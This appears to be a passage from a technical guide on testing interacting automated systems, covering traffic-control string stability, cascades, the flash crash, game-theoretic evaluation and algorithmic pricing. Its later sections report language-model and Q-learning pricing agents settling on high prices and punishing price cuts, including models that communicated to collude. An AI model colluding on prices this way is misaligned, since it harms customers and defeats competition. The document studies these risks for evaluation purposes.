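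The proportion of searches that find a failure is not a failure rate. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, about a thousand times the rate in random simulation, because it started from risky positions and chose the pilots' actions to cause trouble. In the other 82, either no near-collision was possible or the search missed one. The rule of three cannot be used to tell which, because it applies to independent random runs and a search chooses each run based on the last. After repairing the faults a search has found, a team still needs a fresh set of random or correctly weighted runs to estimate how often the repaired systems fail.

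## Detecting oscillation, amplification and cascades

A group of systems can become unstable even if they share a goal and each corrects errors sensibly. For example, several ordering agents might manage the same stock. Each round, every agent reads the shared stock record and orders half of any shortage or returns half of any surplus. An agent working alone cuts a shortage of 100 units to 50, then to 25. Five agents order 250 units between them, which turns the shortage into a surplus of 150. They then return 375 units, leaving a shortage of 225.

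The agents overcorrect as a group because each reacts to the same signal as if no other agent will. Delay makes this worse because they keep correcting a shortage that earlier orders have already filled.

| Agents | Share of the error corrected per round | Record up to date | Record one round old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Settles smoothly | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 100% | Settles in one round | Swings for ever |
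| 3 | 150% | Overshoots, then settles | Swings grow |
| 4 | 200% | Swings for ever | Swings grow |
| 5 | 250% | Swings grow | Swings grow |

The thresholds follow from two equations, in which xₜ is the shortage in round t and g is the total share corrected. With an up-to-date record, xₜ₊₁ = (1 − g)xₜ, and the shortage settles if g is below 2. With the old record, xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − g·xₜ₋₁, and the shortage settles only if g is below 1. A single agent would pass a test with either record.

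A simple measure of oscillation is the ratio of each swing's size to the size of the one before it. The swings fade if the ratio is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. Three agents with the old record start with a shortage of 100, followed by a surplus of 200, so the ratio is 2. Real swings stop growing when they hit a limit, such as a full warehouse or, for the 5G agents described earlier, the capacity of a cell. The ratio then stays at 1, so an engineer should measure the first few swings as well as the final size.

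### Amplification along a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep a gap behind the car in front. If the first car in a line brakes briefly, each car behind reacts to the one ahead. The line is string stable if a disturbance at any frequency does not grow from one car to the next.

Amplification is therefore measured as the size of the speed change in one car divided by its size in the car ahead. If each car adds 10%, a 5 mph dip grows to about 13 mph after ten cars (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). A test with a single follower would record a 5.5 mph dip, which looks harmless. The definition covers every frequency because a car may absorb quick changes of speed and amplify slow ones.

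Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, ranging from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. Each followed a lead car that changed speed on a set schedule. Some changes were steps held for a minute, at speeds from 35 to 75 mph, and others were dips of 6 to 20 mph that lasted five seconds. The researchers could not see the manufacturers' code, so they fitted a model to more than 1,200 miles of driving data:

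acceleration = k₁ × (gap − η − T × own speed) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

Here η is the gap the car would keep at a standstill and T is the time gap it tries to keep while moving. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it reacts to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed. The fitted model also includes a delay of up to a second in sensing the gap and the leader's speed. Without that delay, a line of identical cars is string stable if:

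k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

The delay only makes stability harder to achieve. With the fitted values, the left side is between 0.30 and 0.90, far below 2. All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest following settings.

Gunter and colleagues then put seven identical cars behind a computer-controlled leader at 50 mph and had the leader slow to 44. Each car braked harder than the one ahead, so the 6 mph dip grew by about 23% per car and reached 25 mph by the last one. That car fell below the system's minimum speed of 25 mph, and the system handed control back to the driver.

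In their simulation of the same line, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, so its cruise control would have stayed on. A small error in how much the dip in speed grows from one car to the next is enough to explain the difference. At 16% growth per car, a 6 mph dip becomes 17 mph after seven cars.

The number of cars needed to expose the fault also varied by model. In simulation, one SUV model at its shortest setting showed the fault in lines of more than four vehicles, while a hybrid hatchback did not show it in lines of up to 15. Whether a disturbance grows also depends on its type. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found a 2015 electric car string unstable, although its simulated platoons still damped some disturbances.

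Human drivers also amplify disturbances, and Gunter and colleagues left the comparison between human drivers and cruise control to future work, so these results do not show that cruise control makes traffic worse. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) still describes traditional adaptive cruise control as string unstable. But the measurements above come from 2015 and 2018 cars, so newer models need their own tests.

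### Smoothing traffic on Interstate 24

A car that absorbs disturbances can calm the traffic behind it. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), researchers put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. With people driving every car, a stop-and-go wave formed within about 90 seconds. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the wave disappeared when one car switched to a smoothing controller and came back when that car returned to human driving. The wave's return is strong evidence that the controller had suppressed it.

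CIRCLES, a consortium of universities working with carmakers and the state of Tennessee, set out to do the same with 100 cars on a busy highway. Its plan included checkpoints at which the project could stop. The US Department of Energy required the team to show in simulation that the control algorithm saved energy with a modest share of controlled cars before moving on to small-scale and then medium-scale tests with real cars. The team ran four controlled cars in 2021 and 100 in November 2022.

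*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang et al., 2024) describes how the team trained its controllers. Researchers drove an instrumented car along Interstate 24 near Nashville and recorded 8.8 hours of westbound traffic. In the simulator, a car replaying one of these recordings led a single lane, followed by the controlled car and then by simulated human drivers whose settings made traffic waves grow. Replay suits the lead car because that car has little reason to react to traffic behind it. Simulating one lane was fast, at 2,000 steps a second, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that simulating the whole highway would allow more complex interactions.

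The controller learned by trial and error. Its reward fell if the car accelerated hard, left too small or too large a gap, or strayed from a target speed sent by a central server. The reward also fell if the simulated vehicles burned more fuel. It therefore covered the surrounding traffic, which most cruise control ignores, as well as the controlled car.

Before the road test, the team froze its designs and compared 24 combinations, pairing each of two ways of setting target speeds with each of 12 vehicle controllers. It tested every combination in stop-and-go waves, at a bottleneck and in free-flowing traffic. To pass, a controller had to save fuel in the waves without reducing traffic flow or average speed, let more vehicles through the bottleneck, and do no harm in free flow. The free-flow check matters because a controller that saves fuel in a jam might slow traffic on a clear road.

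The team also simulated the effects of the experiment itself. Ameli and colleagues calculated that if all 100 cars drove the same loop, they would add about 176 vehicles an hour to each set of traffic lights on the route. At one exit, 355 vehicles an hour already made the same left turn. The extra cars could have backed traffic up onto the highway and created the kind of jam the team wanted to prevent, so they split the cars between two overlapping routes.

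Delay was also a problem on the road. The server used commercial traffic data that were typically about three minutes old, and a car at 60 mph covers three miles in that time. The server therefore estimated current conditions and added reports that the controlled cars sent every second.

The test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*. More than 150 trained drivers took turns in the morning rush hour. They steered while the software adjusted the cruise control, mostly by imitating button presses on the steering wheel. Along about four miles of the road, 276 cameras recorded every vehicle, including those outside the experiment.

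### What the hundred cars changed

The strongest signs of an effect are local. On 16 November, Lee and colleagues saw a wave weaken as two cars with active controllers met it, grow as four cars with inactive controllers passed through, and weaken again when more cars with active controllers arrived. An area of high fuel use later that morning coincided with a stretch where every controller was off. No similarly large area appeared the next day, when the controllers were engaged 78% of the time, up from 38%.

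Lee and colleagues call the first case an anecdote and conclude only that the cars may have improved fuel efficiency. They chose these cases afterwards by inspecting traffic maps, and waves can grow or shrink without any controlled car nearby. Traffic may also have differed between the two days.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) covers a narrower part of the test, in which a single car drove differently in one of the four lanes. The cameras showed that speeds varied less, both over time and between vehicles. This evidence is more direct, but it covers only the traffic near one car.

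Estimates of fuel savings are less certain. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, puts energy savings at 15–20% around the controlled cars, but this figure does not cover the whole highway. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of data from the same cameras to estimate the potential savings from smoothing rather than the actual savings from the hundred cars.

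Simulation can isolate the controllers' effect much more easily than a road test can. In *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025), three controlled cars in a line of 20 cut fuel use by 24%. The lead car moved identically in the simulations with and without the controllers, so only the controllers could explain the difference. Nobody can rerun a real rush hour without the controllers, but a future road test could come closer by switching them all on and off at random times, leaving enough time between switches for earlier traffic waves to clear.

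### How far a failure spreads

For cascades, the measure is R, the average number of further failures that each failure triggers directly. One initial failure triggers R others on average, those trigger R², and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each failure causes an average of R further failures, and R is below 1, a single initial failure leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − R) failures. That total is 5 at R = 0.8 and 20 at R = 0.95. Every cascade eventually dies out when R is below 1, but some keep growing until little is left to fail when R is above 1. *Self-organized model of cascade spreading* (2010) uses this formula for average cascade size, and *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies the same approach to power cuts.

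An engineer can estimate R by causing one failure in each run and tracing the rest back to their causes. If 100 runs produce 500 failures, other failures triggered 400 of them, so R is 400/500, or 0.8. The estimate takes many runs because dangerous and fairly safe systems can look alike in most runs. If the number of failures each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, 45% of cascades stop at the first failure when R is 0.8, and 39% when it is 0.95. The average cascade is larger at 0.95 mainly because of occasional very large cascades.

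Measuring R in each system separately can also make linked systems look safer than they are. In two linked systems, a failure might trigger an average of 0.3 more in its own system and 0.8 in the other. Tested alone, each system has an R of 0.3, and one initial failure leads to an expected total of about 1.4, including itself. When the systems are connected, 100 failures in each lead to 30 + 80 = 110 in each at the next step, so R is 1.1. With more kinds of failure, an engineer can put the averages in a matrix and calculate its largest eigenvalue, which is R for the combined system.

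The formula assumes that the cascade branches like a tree and that each failure acts independently. *Analysis of the impact degree distribution in metabolic networks* (2011) notes that real networks generally contain loops. Two small failures may also overload a third component that would have survived either one alone. R then rises as the cascade uses up spare capacity, so an engineer should estimate it separately for early and later steps.

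### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices, already down more than 4% for the day, fell a further 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. US regulators traced this "flash crash" to a feedback loop in the market for stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a share index. A fund was using an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell the equivalent of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, while other buyers withdrew.

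In this account, the program treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. That assumption, reasonable in an ordinary market, failed when much of the trading was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

The futures exchange rejected the emphasis on this seller, replying that the order made up less than 9% of trading while it ran and that the program sold more than half of the order as prices recovered. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

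*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) recreates the fund's selling in an agent-based model, a simulation in which prices emerge from the orders of many individual traders. The model produced a crash and recovery, with offers to buy falling almost to zero just before the crash. It did not reproduce the long period of volatility after the real crash, because its traders followed simple random rules and could not react to volatility over time. A large seller can cause such a crash in this model, but other causes could produce a similar price chart, so the simulation does not settle who caused the real one.

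A more general market simulator, *ABIDES* (2019), lets researchers set each trader's network delay and computation time, and identifies the trader behind every order, which ordinary market data do not. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in a Realistic Limit Order Book Market Simulation* (2020) reports that ABIDES keeps time in nanoseconds and can replay a historical period from recorded orders. It is therefore well suited to testing how delay affects a group of trading programs.

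*Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) describes an option in ABIDES that adds occasional large shocks to an asset's underlying value, which makes prices within a day look more realistic. Because these shocks are inputs to the simulation, a price jump they cause is not a finding about the traders. To test whether the traders can cause a crash themselves, an engineer should turn the shocks off.

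### Language-model traders that think alike

Language-model traders could move a market together because they copy one another or because they reason alike. The evidence on copying is fairly reassuring. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that Hansen and Lee repeated a classic herding experiment, using language models instead of finance professionals. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for people.

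Similar reasoning is harder to avoid. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how closely the remaining parts matched. If N traders have leftover trades with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's average is:

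(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks only the first term. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Averaging ten traders therefore reduces the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent, and adding more traders cannot reduce it below 0.010. The correlation was higher between more capable models, but that trend comes from 21 pairs among only seven models and needs testing on a larger set.

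Ross and colleagues then ran a market in which language models replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as the models' share rose. In another condition, every model received eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. When models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

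That condition was extreme because the comments all agreed and told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the models were partly following instructions. Each market also contained only one kind of language model. The experiment shows that a shared false signal can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but not how often this would happen. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, found no study that had applied measures of herding to language-model agents trading in live markets.

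### Looking for thresholds

An engineer can find out where a group becomes unstable by disturbing it in a small, repeatable way, such as slowing one car or cancelling one delivery, and measuring what follows. Repeating the test with larger disturbances helps, because a market that absorbs a small sale may run out of buyers during a large one. The test also needs disturbances of different lengths, because string stability depends on frequency.

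Delay is usually the easiest condition to vary. The engineer keeps everything else fixed and lengthens the delay until the swings stop fading. The swings fade very slowly near that threshold, so slow fading is a useful warning. If each swing is half the size of the last, a disturbance shrinks to below a tenth of its original size in four swings. At a ratio of 0.9 this takes 22 swings, and at 0.99 about 230. A short run near the threshold may therefore end before anyone can tell whether the system is stable.

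An engineer can learn more about the effect of adding agents from two sets of runs than from one. In the first set, every agent keeps its normal settings as the group grows. In the second, the engineer divides a fixed total correction among the agents. For example, if the ordering agents from the start of this section shared a total correction of 50%, the stock would settle however many there were. If the system is stable in the second set but not the first, that suggests the group is correcting too much in total, which a limit on total orders might fix.

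Each shared component also needs its own test run. A team testing trading agents could first give them different news but the same model, then different models but the same news. If only the first change prevents a crash, buying models from several suppliers will not solve the problem.

Some thresholds appear only when conditions change together. In *Stochastic and Dynamic Fundamental Diagram for Mixed Traffic* (2026), traffic became steadier as the share of automated cars rose from none to a third, two thirds and all. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026), however, found that more automated cars increased traffic flow at medium and high speeds but reduced it at low speeds. Grouping them at higher shares raised the road's capacity, but flow fell more sharply once traffic exceeded that capacity. A team that varied only the share of automated cars, at a single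 speed, could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

The team should set operating limits well short of any threshold it finds in simulation. The simulated line of cruise-control cars was unstable, like the real one, but the disturbance grew more slowly in simulation.

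## Testing systems that adapt to one another

A system can pass a test with every partner in the testbed and still do badly a year after release because its partners have changed by then. Simulated drivers may brake and swerve in response to a new car, but they follow the same policy in every run. In a real city, a rival company can study how the new cars drive and adjust its own cars, and a program that learns will adjust itself. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) warn in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that a policy learned against fixed partners can become useless once those partners change.

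Suppose two companies run self-driving delivery fleets in the same city, and each can set its software to drive cautiously or aggressively. The table shows what a fleet earns per trip.

| | Other fleet is cautious | Other fleet is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious fleet earns | $3 | $1 |
| Aggressive fleet earns | $5 | $0 |

A team that tests only cautious fleets will report that both companies earn $3 a trip. But either company could raise its earnings to $5 by switching to aggressive driving, which would leave the other with $1. If both switch, they block each other at junctions and earn nothing.

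### Regret and equilibrium

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, a player's regret is the most it could gain by changing its own strategy while everyone else keeps theirs:

regret = best earnings from switching alone − current earnings

The regret of a combination of strategies is the most that any player could gain by switching strategy alone. It is 5 − 3 = 2 when both fleets are cautious and 1 − 0 = 1 when both are aggressive. A combination with zero regret is a Nash equilibrium.

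The fleets have three equilibria. In two of them, one fleet is aggressive and earns $5 while the other is cautious and earns $1. The aggressive fleet would drop to $3 by switching, and the cautious one would drop to nothing. In the third, each company mixes the two styles. If the other fleet is cautious on a share p of its trips, a fleet can expect to earn:

cautious: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

aggressive: 5p + 0(1 − p) = 5p

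The two payoffs are equal when p is one third, at 5/3, or about $1.67. That is little more than half of the $3 that the test with cautious fleets predicted. Each company drives aggressively on two thirds of its trips, so both are aggressive in four out of nine encounters.

Testers can also use regret to work out how strong a remedy has to be. A fine of just over $2 for each aggressive trip would make caution the better choice whatever the other company did, and both fleets would earn $3.

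### Estimating the payoffs by simulation

A real team doesn't know the payoffs in advance, and driving software has far more than two settings. Empirical game-theoretic analysis, which Michael Wellman and other researchers have developed since the early 2000s, uses simulation to fill in the table. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey the method, which works as a loop:

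1. Choose a few candidate strategies for each player.
2. Simulate each combination of strategies many times.
3. Average the results to estimate what each player earns in each combination.
4. Find the equilibria of the resulting table.
5. Search outside the table for a strategy that would earn more against an equilibrium, for example by training a new program against it.
6. Add that strategy to the table and repeat until the gains are small or the budget runs out.

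The second step can require a very large number of simulations. Twenty fleets with five strategies each have about 95 trillion combinations (5²⁰). If the fleets are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, which leaves 10,626. Checking one suspected equilibrium takes far less work. To find the regret when all twenty fleets are cautious, the team needs results only for that combination and the four in which one fleet switches to another strategy.

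Analysts can also simplify the game by letting a few players stand for many. One study that Wellman and colleagues cite analysed markets of up to 216 traders as games between four or six, and the resulting errors were small compared with the ordinary variation between runs. Adjusting scores for luck also saves computing time. In a contest between trading programs that ran simulated computer manufacturers, each run took seven hours of processor time, and the results depended heavily on how much customers happened to buy. Correcting for that demand cut the runs needed by up to half. Analysis of the same contest helped explain the bouts of ruinous price cutting in its 2003 tournament.

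### Strategies left out of the table

An equilibrium in the table may disappear when the team adds a strategy, and adding strategies does not always bring the answer closer to the equilibrium of the full game. Wellman and colleagues give an example with two players and four strategies. If the analyst adds the strategies in numerical order, the equilibria of the successive tables have true regrets of 3, 4, 5 and 0, so stopping after three strategies gives a worse answer than stopping after one. If the analyst instead adds strategy 4 second, because it is the best response to strategy 1, the analyst finds the full game's equilibrium at that step.

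A new program trained only against the latest equilibrium may do well against that mixture of strategies and badly against strategies from earlier rounds. A popular version of the method, called policy-space response oracles, lets the analyst choose which opponents each new program trains against, for example by keeping every earlier strategy in the training mixture with at least a small probability.

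In the fleet example, the table leaves out any strategy that depends on what the other fleet did before. Suppose a third setting makes a fleet drive cautiously until the other fleet is aggressive, and then drive aggressively whenever they meet again. Over ten encounters with it, an aggressive fleet would earn $5 in the first and nothing in the other nine, an average of $0.50 per encounter. If both companies choose the third setting, they earn $3 each per encounter and neither can gain by switching. The original three equilibria still exist, so the analysis doesn't show whether the companies will earn $3 each or reach an outcome that is much worse for at least one of them.

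### False equilibria from noise

Because the payoffs are averages from a limited number of runs, an error in one of them can make a combination of strategies look like an equilibrium when it is not. Suppose the average payoff of zero for two aggressive fleets comes from each fleet earning $2 a trip in 98% of runs and losing $98 in the other 2% because of an expensive crash. A team that simulates this combination 50 times has a 36% chance of seeing no crash (0.98⁵⁰) and recording a payoff of $2 for each fleet. Since a cautious fleet earns only $1 against an aggressive one, the team would then conclude that two aggressive fleets are in equilibrium and doing reasonably well.

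Wellman and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 100 randomly generated auction games. With 100 runs per combination, the analysis produced many false equilibria, which steadily disappeared as the number of runs rose to 1,000.

The bootstrap is one way to measure this uncertainty. The analyst draws a new set of results at random from the recorded runs, allowing repeats, then rebuilds the table and recalculates the regret of the reported equilibrium. Doing this many times gives a range of plausible values. In a small auction with 20 runs per combination, 50 redraws gave an average regret of 0.24, and 95% of the values were no higher than 0.72. The true regret was 0.01. The bootstrap would not be enough for the team with the crashing fleets, because it can only redraw results the team has already seen. For rare and serious events, the team also needs a search or weighted sampling.

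### Partners kept out of development

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is most useful when a team can guess what strategies others might adopt. A team that can't guess them can test its system with held-out partners, which are agents that played no part in developing the system. Machine-learning researchers similarly test an image classifier on pictures that weren't used to train it.

Melting Pot, a set of more than 80 such tests that Leibo and colleagues released in 2021, puts agents into familiar games with unfamiliar partners. The researchers give the example of a carmaker that does not know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. In some tests the new agents are visitors among a larger group of unfamiliar agents, and in others they are residents who meet a few unfamiliar agents. A third kind of test fills the game with copies of one agent to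 find out what would happen if everyone behaved as that agent does.

The researchers trained some agents to maximise the group's average reward instead of their own. In one game where cooperating is risky, two of these agents scored about as well as their selfish counterparts in training, but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. In another game, a group did well until the researchers filled it with copies of a single member. Some members had learned a specialised job and relied on others to do the rest.

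*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) kept this approach. A later contest applied it to language-model agents in Concordia, the simulation library described earlier. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 25 teams submitted agents for situations such as haggling and deciding whether to strike. The average score in the final tests was 0.426, where 1 is the theoretical maximum. Several entrants said that their agents had scored markedly higher during development, when the entrants could see the scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been overfitted to the development scenarios. All the agents used the same small model from 2024, so the low average is weak evidence about current models. The drop between development and final testing is still a reason to keep some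 partners out of development. A partner no longer tests how well a system generalizes once a team has tuned the system to do better with that partner.

### How current models do with strangers

Recent studies reach different conclusions about whether language models can coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can switch on a light as a signal without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the light means. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can instead give up 5 points to show the animal directly, which guarantees a total of 5.

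Paying is the sensible choice with a stranger. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro considered paying but decided that a light would usually mean a cat. Its partner, GPT-5.2, decided that the light naturally meant a dog. When Hayler and colleagues gave the agents a short written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions, they consistently chose the safe option. But in other games, the rule made agents too careful to develop a useful convention as they played.

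In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results with newer models and a different procedure. They gave each model up to two hours to write a game-playing program, test it against itself and improve it. They told the model that the program would later play with partners it had never met. The table gives average scores in a cooking game on a layout where the players have to settle on a convention during play.

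| How the players were made | Score with the partner from development | Score with a partner from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning by self-play | 145 | −81 |
| GPT-6 Astra writing code | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 writing code | 174 | 172 |

A test with the original partner would have shown only a modest difference between the three methods. The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the score with the original partner instead, more capable models had a larger gap between their scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners, because they were better at inventing specialised conventions.

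Written conventions helped programs cooperate in Hanabi, a card game in which players give one another hints. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored an average of 12.1 when paired with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. With a description of those conventions, they scored 20.0, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Companies whose systems will interact could therefore avoid some failures by publishing their conventions, even if they keep their code private.

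These games give all the players the same reward, so the results show that recent models can avoid misunderstandings with an unfamiliar partner that has the same goal, but not how they would cope with one that gains by exploiting them. The partners are also fixed before the test begins, whereas competitors can keep changing their systems for years.

### Pricing programs that learn to avoid competing

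Pricing is a useful test of these methods because researchers have studied adaptive pricing programs both in simulation and in a real market. Two shops that charge high prices are in much the same position as two cautious fleets. Each can gain by undercutting the other, but both lose if that starts a price war. Unlike cooperation between the fleets, cooperation between the shops makes customers pay more.

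Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated shops that set prices by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimate of how profitable each price will be in the long run, given the recent prices of both shops. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random. After each round, it updates the entry for the price it has just used:

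new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The programs could not communicate, started with no information about the market and had no instructions to cooperate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions and continued each one until the programs' behaviour settled.

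The programs typically ended up with prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. At the competitive level, neither shop can gain in a single round by changing its price. At higher prices, each shop could gain once by undercutting its rival, so those prices last only if undercutting is unprofitable over time. Calvano and colleagues found that the programs had learned to punish a price cut with temporarily lower prices, then gradually return to the old level. This is similar to the third setting in the fleet example.

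The punishment is important evidence because prices can also be high by mistake. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which programs without any memory kept prices high, even though they could not punish a rival for its past actions. Those programs had probably failed to learn the best strategy, and a competent competitor could have undercut them. An engineer who finds high prices in a simulation should therefore force one program to cut its price and watch how the others respond.

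One objection is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. They update one entry at a time and needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. At one price a day, even 100,000 rounds would take more than 270 years. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier, and that they chose to study what the programs eventually learn, not how fast. They accept that the time scale is an open issue. Another objection is that real markets are more complicated than two identical shops with predictable demand. In further simulations, cooperation weakened as the number of shops grew but remained substantial with three or four. It also persisted when the shops differed and when the market changed randomly.

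### Language models as price setters

The objection about time is weaker for language models, which do not have to learn a market from scratch. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) placed two GPT-4 agents in a similar simulated market for 300 rounds, which is less than a year at one price a day. Each agent saw its own sales and profits, both agents' prices for the last 100 rounds, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. Each was told to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest cooperating or mention that the competitor was also a computer program.

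The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The first repeated the importance of profit, and the second added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices and profits above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's. Neither prompt looks like an invitation to collude, so reading them would not have been enough to predict the result.

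To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to saved points in the runs and replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. In 3,024 such trials, prices rose by an average of about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes in every trial, but this alone cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

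The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. When a competitor cut its price by $1, agents with the first prompt cut their own price by about 10 cents on average in the next round, and agents with the second prompt cut theirs by about 2 cents. These responses are consistent with punishment but far milder than a price war.

Critics of earlier pricing programs also argued that competitors could easily exploit them. Fish and colleagues reply that language models perform well in many settings, and they found similar results when the two shops used different kinds of pricing agent. A stronger test would be the fifth step of the loop above, in which the engineer trains a program to earn as much as possible against the pricing agent. If such a program can profit by undercutting the agent, the high prices may not last.

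In the latest version of the paper, from August 2026, the results also hold with GPT-5.2, with random changes in demand and with shops of unequal appeal. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they studied only one length of time. For example, its customers follow a fixed formula, whereas real customers might use shopping agents that adapt too. The agents could also communicate only through prices. Fish and colleagues mention a later experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models could communicate in other ways and did so to collude, so a test without those channels may understate the risk of collusion in a real market.

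### German petrol stations

The field evidence comes from Germany, where algorithmic pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how it affected stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what it costs them. No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden, lasting changes in pricing patterns that suggested that software was setting prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available.

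Simply comparing stations with and without the software could mislead, because a station might adopt it when local conditions are already changing. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by the station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station itself, because a decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on conditions in one street. The method could still give a wrong answer if headquarters made another change at the same time that affected margins.

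Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely helped stations judge demand, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that the software may have softened competition.

The clearest result comes from areas with exactly two stations, where Assad and colleagues, in a 2020 working paper, found no change in margins when only one station adopted the software and a 28% increase when both did. A trial at only one of the two stations would probably have missed the effect. The direction of the change matches the simulations, but the study doesn't show what kind of algorithm the stations used or whether it punished price cuts. It therefore cannot confirm that the programs cooperated in the way Calvano and colleagues describe.

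## Language-model agents in simulated markets and towns

Software that prices petrol makes one kind of decision, but a language-model agent that shops for a customer has to find sellers, question them, compare their offers and decide when to pay. It can do any of these badly even if nobody's goals conflict. A bad result from a group of such agents has at least three possible explanations. Their goals may conflict, they may lack the skill for the task, or they may be playing a part that the wording of the scenario suggested. The first problem calls for new goals or rules, the second for a better model, and the third for new instructions.

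### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Microsoft released the simulated market Magentic Marketplace in October 2025 (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Every customer and every business in it has its own agent. All agents can send text messages and check for new ones, but only customers' agents can search for businesses and pay, and only businesses' agents can propose orders.

The researchers generated artificial customers and businesses for two trades, Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A typical customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 and 300. The researchers ran each experiment five times and scored each purchase by its benefit to the customer:

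utility = value × fit − price

Each customer's score is value times fit, minus the price paid. Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. Value is twice the average price of the items, so flautas that cost $11 on average have a value of $22. Paying $10 for them at a restaurant with both requested amenities leaves the customer $12 better off, while paying $9 at one without live music leaves the customer $9 worse off. The market's welfare is the sum of all customers' scores.

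Because the researchers had created the market, they could calculate the best possible welfare, in which every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all the requirements. They also calculated the results of simpler rules, such as buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu, regardless of amenities. When the agents wrote their own searches and paged through the results, the stronger models beat that rule but fell short of the optimum. When the system handed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum, so most of their earlier shortfall came from search.

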